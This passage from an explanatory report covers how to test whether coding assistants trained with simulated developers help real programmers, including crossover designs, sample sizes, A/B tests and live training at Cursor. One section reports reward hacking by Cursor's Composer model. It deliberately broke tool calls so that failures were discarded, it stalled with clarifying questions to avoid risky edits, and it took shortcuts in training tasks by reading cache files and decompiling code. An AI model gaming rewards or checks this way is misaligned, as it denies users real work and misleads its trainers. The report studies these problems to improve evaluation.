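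Drug trials handle carryover with a washout period, a break that lets the first drug leave the body. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) notes that crossovers are most common for treatments whose effect ends when the treatment stops. But a programmer can't unlearn a technique during a break, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024). They reviewed 67 crossover experiments in software engineering and found that only about 3 per cent included carryover in the statistical model. A bad first experience can also make people drop out. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the example of website users who meet a serious bug in the first period and don't come back for the second.

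A reasonable compromise is a crossover in the field, with five tasks in a row for each assistant. Three assistants can come in six orders, and equal numbers of programmers should get each order. The analysis would then estimate

log-odds of acceptance = assistant + block + previous assistant + forecast time + programmer.

The block term accounts for practice and fatigue, and the previous-assistant term accounts for carryover. The last term accounts for programmers whose work reviewers accept more often, whichever assistant they use. Frattini and colleagues recommend this kind of model, called a mixed model, over simple tests that compare only the assistants.

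The first block also works as a small between-person study, because nobody has used another assistant yet. If the difference between assistants is much larger there than in later blocks, carryover is a likely reason. Because the first block has only a third of the data, this check will only catch a large carryover effect.

### What to measure

The researchers should choose one main outcome and publish it before the study starts. If they test five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level and the assistants are equally good, they have a 23 per cent chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one.

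A suitable main outcome is the share of tasks on which the programmer submits, within 90 minutes, a change that a reviewer from the same project would merge. The review is needed because passing tests is a poor guide to what maintainers accept, as METR's maintainer reviews showed. People working on their own projects usually carry on until the job is done, so without a time limit, acceptance would be close to 100 per cent for all three assistants. In Kumar and colleagues' sessions of about an hour, participants were satisfied with the result on 16 of 29 issues (55 per cent), which leaves room for an assistant to do better or worse.

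Researchers should count abandoned tasks as not accepted, because dropping them makes the worse condition look better than it was. In METR's repeat trial, one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The other outcomes help to explain the main one.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of active work, from screen recordings | People do other things while the agent runs |
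| Corrections | Messages that repeat or enforce something the programmer already said | Some people fix the code by hand and say nothing |
| Understanding | A day later, the programmer predicts what the new code does with several inputs | They may have written part of it themselves |
| Willingness to reuse | The programmer picks an assistant for one more task | People may prefer a pleasant assistant to a useful one |

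Researchers have to measure time from a recording, because people judge it badly. In METR's first trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. They expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

Becker and colleagues found that 69 per cent of developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which can be a good reason to keep a tool that isn't faster. It is therefore worth measuring whether developers would use an assistant again, but not as a substitute for measuring time saved. In reporting its May survey on AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer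 complex quantitative questions accurately.

The developers were much better at judging how long one task would take relative to another. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat longer. Simply comparing average times gave a slowdown of 34 per cent, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced it to 19 per cent.

Even a recording may not show clearly how long a task took. Some developers in the repeat trial found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. Researchers could ask participants to do one task at a time, which would make time easier to measure but the work less realistic. If time matters, they shouldn't ask participants to think aloud, which is why Kumar and colleagues, who did ask for this, didn't analyse how long activities took.

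Transcripts can suggest, but not prove, why one assistant did better. In *Sharp Tools*, participants who split an issue into steps succeeded on 83 per cent of their issues, compared with 38 per cent for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Participants also succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent expert knowledge, and on 2 of the 7 where they didn't. Working in steps may help, but participants chose how to work, and those who knew the project best may have been more likely both to guide the agent and to succeed. Kumar and colleagues also warn against generalising broadly from so few issues.

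If training makes an assistant raise one decision at a time, more programmers might work in steps. The proposed study could test this because it assigns the assistants at random.

### How many programmers

Suppose reviewers would accept the work on 50 per cent of tasks with the initial assistant and 60 per cent with the trained one. The usual aim is 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.6, the number of sessions needed for each assistant is

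*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 385.

This assumes that every session comes from a different person. Sessions from the same programmer tend to have similar results, so the tenth session adds less information than the first. If each programmer does *k* sessions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of sessions grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With 10 sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A between-person study then needs about 730 sessions, or 73 programmers, for each assistant.

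*The use of the cluster randomized crossover design in clinical trials* explains that treating grouped observations as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is. With a design effect of 1.9, ignoring the grouping would raise a test's false positive rate from 5 per cent to about 15 per cent.

In a crossover, a programmer who succeeds at nearly everything does so with both assistants, and this similarity cancels out of the comparison. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the design effect as

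1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η,

where *m* is the number of sessions per programmer with each assistant, ρ is the correlation between sessions with the same assistant, and η is the correlation between sessions with different ones. With five sessions per assistant and both correlations at 0.1, this is 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The table compares two assistants, with 10 sessions per programmer and ρ = 0.1 throughout.

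| Design | Design effect | Total sessions | Total programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 1.90 | 1,460 | 146 |
| Crossover, η = 0.10 | 0.90 | 690 | 70 |
| Crossover, η = 0.05 | 1.15 | 890 | 89 |
| Crossover, η = 0 | 1.40 | 1,080 | 108 |

The crossover needs about half as many people if programmers' results are as consistent across assistants as they are with one assistant. The saving shrinks if some people do well with one assistant and others with another. The correlations between a programmer's results, both with one assistant and across assistants, are guesses until a pilot study has estimated them. *Communicating benign biopsy results by telephone in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a hospital crossover trial, had no evidence about its correlations, so its sample size was cautiously calculated as if it weren't a crossover.

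With a third assistant, the same 70 programmers would do 15 sessions each, or 1,050 in total. If every session lasted the full 90 minutes, their pay would be about $79,000 at METR's lower rate and $236,000 at its higher one. The study would need to recruit 82 people to allow for 15 per cent dropping out.

Seventy people are enough for one main comparison, which should be between the initial and simulator-trained versions. In the invented results above, the simulator-trained and third versions differed by 4 points with programmers, and detecting a difference that small would take about 430 people. A study of 70 could still rule out a large benefit from practice in conversation, and it should report the full range of differences that fit the data.

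The estimate of how much of the simulator gain transferred will also be imprecise. If the study finds a 10-point gain with programmers, the 95 per cent interval will run from about 3 to 17 points. If the gain with the simulator was 24 points, anywhere from an eighth to almost three quarters of it could have transferred.

Most experiments are much smaller than this. The median crossover experiment in Frattini and colleagues' review had 21 participants. With 10 sessions per participant, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, roughly the same limit as with the 17 developers who tried ToM-SWE. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that training doesn't help.

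### Mistakes the design should prevent

| Mistaken conclusion | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Programmers did well with the trained assistant, so the training helped them | The initial version as a comparison |
| The gain came from practice in conversation | A version with equal training and no simulator |
| The assistant learned to work with any user | A held-out simulator as well as programmers |
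| People answer questions as readily as the simulator does | Programmers' own tasks, with no written specification |
| The assistant saved time, because it felt faster | Recorded working time |
| Training made little difference, when habits had carried over | Random order, and a separate look at the first block |
| More than a thousand sessions must give a precise answer | An analysis that groups sessions by programmer |
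| A small study found no difference, so there is none | A sample size set in advance, and a reported interval |

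## Learning from assistants in everyday use

Companies that make coding assistants can run much larger comparisons than a study of 70 programmers. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of its product and the rest another. If the versions differed only in whether the model had trained with a simulated developer, the difference in users' results would be the gain with people from that training, which we need to calculate transfer.

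Large samples matter because the gains are often small. Suppose users keep 60 per cent of an assistant's edits, and training raises that to 61.4 per cent. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent power takes about 20,000 independent sessions per version. It takes more sessions if the same people contribute many of them, which is why *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) treats users, rather than single suggestions, as the unit of analysis in its A/B tests.

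Some companies avoid the question of transfer by training on their users' reactions directly.

### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor makes a code editor and a coding model for it, Composer. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the computer in such an environment is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They call research on simulated users promising, but say that any model of a user introduces error. They therefore also train Composer on sessions with real users.

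Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor turns those responses into rewards and uses them to train a new version. This version must pass a set of automatic evaluations before Cursor releases it to users, whose responses are used in the next round. Each round takes about five hours.

The speed helps keep the data on-policy, meaning the reactions come from the version of the model being trained. Reactions to an older version could push the model further in a direction that has stopped helping. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch.

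In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, a version Cursor has since replaced, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and latency, the time users wait, by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The latency figure must be a relative change. If the others are too, a dissatisfaction rate of 30 per cent, for example, would have fallen to 29.1 per cent. The shorter wait could explain some of that drop.

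Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor measures quality in such tests. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Another uses a language model to assess satisfaction from the user's next message. Moving on to the next feature is treated as a sign of satisfaction, and pasting an error report as a sign of failure.

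### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, because Cursor discarded any example that contained a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it learned that it wouldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than any edit the user is more likely to reject than keep. This is true even if the answer won't help, and it is true again on the next turn. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend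 and changed the reward.

ColBench's reward also doesn't penalize questions, but an assistant has to submit code eventually to score anything. Before Cursor changed Composer's reward, it gave the model no incentive to make a risky edit, however long the model put the edit off.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done and will object. This holds only if their objections affect the reward. A user whose task failed after a deliberately broken tool call may well have complained, but Cursor had discarded that example. Live training avoids errors in simulating users' reactions, but the company still has to interpret the real reactions correctly.

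Models can also find shortcuts in simulated training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some, an agent removes a feature from a working code base, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Users would be unlikely to object to either trick, because their projects seldom contain a hidden copy of the answer.

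### Matching training to real use

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor makes the simulated part of training resemble its product. The model trains with tools equivalent to those in the editor, and Cursor runs a copy of its production servers to support this training. Rewards cover coding style and communication as well as correctness. A length penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off, so unnecessary work lowers the reward more on an easy request than on a hard one.

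Cursor tests the model on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median request is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks in the report. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench. Separate evaluations cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that the agent should answer without editing anything.

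This includes several things ColBench leaves out, such as the repository and very short requests. But the report describes a training task as a prompt followed by the agent's actions and the tools' responses, with no user replies along the way. CursorBench also reflects how engineers at one AI company write requests, and they presumably know the assistant's habits better than most customers do.

### Learning from suggestions and finished code

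Cursor had already used live training for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

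0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't show this, because a model can raise it by offering only the easiest suggestions.

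Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent finally wrote, whether or not they had used the model's suggestion. When programmers rejected a suggestion, the model could learn from the better answer they wrote instead, and not just from the fact that its suggestion was wrong. Over five months, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent, but the share of users' code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent.

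The five-month figures compare different periods, so changes in users or projects could explain part of the rise. Acceptance also rose among users outside the company, from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one group's habits. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise. Training on it could teach the model to reproduce quick hacks.

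### Comparing models in real sessions

The largest published experiment on design choices in a coding agent took place on the web platform of OpenHands, an open-source agent. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses data from over 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users who had agreed to data collection. The platform randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation and asked users for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent stopped work.

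Only about 5 per cent of sessions received a rating, 1,747 in all. To make use of the others, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had pushed code to the shared repository. Their method, PULSE, estimates average satisfaction as

mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions),

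where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The predictions were poor for single sessions, with a correlation of 0.29 with real ratings, but they narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40 per cent. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. They were similar on most features, though people who gave ratings sent more messages.

Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 raised satisfaction by 5.0 per cent (95% interval 2.0 to 8.1). Replacing Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 lowered it by 6.9 per cent (2.1 to 11.6), although GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5's user ratings and benchmark scores relative to Sonnet 4's.

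| Type of task | Difference in users' ratings (%) | Difference in benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automatic build checks | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Writing tests | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | +19.0 |

The row on vaguely described issues is the most relevant to simulated developers because its benchmark, Ambig-SWE, includes a simulated user. GPT-5 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the benchmark but slightly worse with people. However, some types of task had as few as 35 ratings. If this row had only 35 for each model, the margin of error would be roughly 14 points either way, so the 6.1-point difference with people could easily be chance.

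Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. But the figures in the table give a correlation of about +0.3, or −0.35 without the row on build checks. Seven types of task are too few to establish a correlation. The drop in overall satisfaction is better evidence that a model can score higher on benchmarks and still please users less.

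Arena, a company that ranks AI models based on real use, randomly assigns models to people who bring their own work to its website. Its Agent Arena leaderboard compares sessions on signals such as users' approval, praise and complaints, whether a correction worked, and how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command. The site handled 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5 per cent were writing code and 8.9 per cent were debugging.

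On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346, and Fable and Opus were within 12 points of it. Fable's large overall lead therefore seems to come mostly from other signals, such as how well it responds to corrections. Fable's median time per task was one hour and its median cost was $33.11, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 1,291. Someone choosing an assistant may care more about these differences in time and cost than about the ranking.

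Agent Arena ranks Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same order as the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark does, and it agreed with SWE-WhatIf's replays on nine of ten pairs of models. But Carnegie Mellon University's earlier *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* found that the ranking from live programmers differed from the rankings from static benchmarks.

Arena's users also tend to start by asking for a complete piece of work, which is less common among SWE-chat's developers. Arena's users could not connect their GitHub repositories directly until August 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena's ranking may therefore be less informative about long-term work on an existing project.

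### What an A/B test can't remove

When programmers choose their own assistants, differences in the assistants' results may partly reflect differences between the programmers. For example, experienced programmers may prefer one assistant and give it harder tasks, which could make it look worse. Assigning assistants at random in an A/B test removes this problem and some others, but not all.

| Problem | Does an A/B test remove it? |
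|---|---|
| Users choose their assistant | Yes, among people who already use the product |
| Users choose their tasks | At first, but they may bring harder work once they trust a version |
| Users and projects change over time | Yes, if both versions run at the same time |
| Users who give up don't complain | No |
| Users keep code they haven't read | No |
| Companies choose which results to publish | No |

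A company that counted only complaints in the OpenHands data would have chosen the model that users liked less. In rated conversations, users sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Sonnet 4. A language model checking those messages for complaints found signs of a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of GPT-5's conversations and 28 per cent of Sonnet 4's. Yet users rated GPT-5 lower, and it pushed code in 45 per cent of conversations, compared with 61 per cent for Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues think users often gave up on GPT-5 earlier.

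The number of kept edits is a similarly weak measure, because it can rise when faults become harder to spot. Suppose an assistant makes 100 edits, of which 80 are correct, and users keep those and 10 of the 20 faulty ones. If a new version makes just as many faulty edits but users miss the faults more often and keep 12 of them, the number of kept edits rises by 2.2 per cent, about as much as in Cursor's test. SWE-chat's code survival rate has the same problem. A company could check for this by asking engineers to review a random sample of kept edits from both versions, without telling them which version wrote each one.

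The results of A/B tests can also reflect changes other than the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found that users dismissed 22.4 per cent fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing suggestions they had already ignored, even though the model was the same. In a later test, a new model and a changed editor together reduced dismissals by 10.06 per cent, but this wasn't statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

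Microsoft also reports that Copilot users may have kept slightly less suggested text in that test, though this difference wasn't significant either. Disclosing this possible drawback makes the company's account of its own product more credible. Cursor's three figures are harder to judge because all three are improvements and we don't know what else the company measured.

### Combining simulators, logs and live users

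Simulated developers, recorded sessions and live users have different weaknesses as sources of training data.

| | Simulated developers | Recorded sessions | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computing for both sides of every conversation | Low per session, but filtering takes work | Little extra per session, but requires a popular product |
| Safety | Mistakes stay in a test environment | Training exposes nobody to new mistakes | A bad version can damage real projects |
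| Privacy | A role-played simulator needs no user data | Requires stored conversations and code | Requires collecting reactions from private work |
| Speed | Many conversations at once | Available immediately, but shows reactions to older assistants | Hours per update, and longer as tasks get longer |
| Bias | Users are too patient and well informed | Leaves out people who didn't record or share their work | Favours current users and whatever the product can measure |

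A team could start with recorded sessions, since these can improve both the simulator and the assistant. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses SWE-chat to learn profiles of individual users and a prompt that describes how users behave. A language model then plays those users in new coding conversations, and the assistant trains on its own final reply in each conversation.

Recorded complaints can also train an assistant directly. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method asks the model how likely each word of its original answer would have been if it had already seen the objection. For the *i*-th word, *y*ᵢ, the training signal is

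log π(*y*ᵢ | request, objection, earlier words) − log π(*y*ᵢ | request, earlier words).

The method gives a negative score to words in the answer that the user's objection makes less likely, so the model learns which part was wrong. It doesn't need ratings or simulated users, but it can't learn from users who leave without commenting.

The team could then do most of the training with tests and simulated developers, where an early version's mistakes do no harm. Before release, the team could replay recorded situations in which the assistant should hold back, as Microsoft does for Copilot. If a language model judges any of these results, it shouldn't be one of the models being compared, since Arena (2026) found that such judges choose their own responses 70 per cent more often than people choose those responses.

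Live training is probably best kept for what the simulator gets wrong, such as how many questions people will tolerate. Users should know about it and be able to refuse. Whenever the assistant games the reward in a new way, the team can add a simulated task that catches it, so that later versions encounter the problem before release.

A company that releases a new version every few hours also needs to keep a small group of users on an old one, because A/B tests that each compare a version with the previous one don't directly show how much the assistant has improved overall. The Copilot report warns against adding up the results of such tests to estimate the total improvement. The drawback is that some people have to work with an older assistant for a few months.

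The same tests could show how far to trust the simulator. For each A/B test, the team could also compare the two versions with simulated developers. After 30 of these comparisons, the team would know how often the version that did better in simulation also did better with people, and roughly how large a simulated gain had to be before users benefited. Companies that release often probably have most of the data already.
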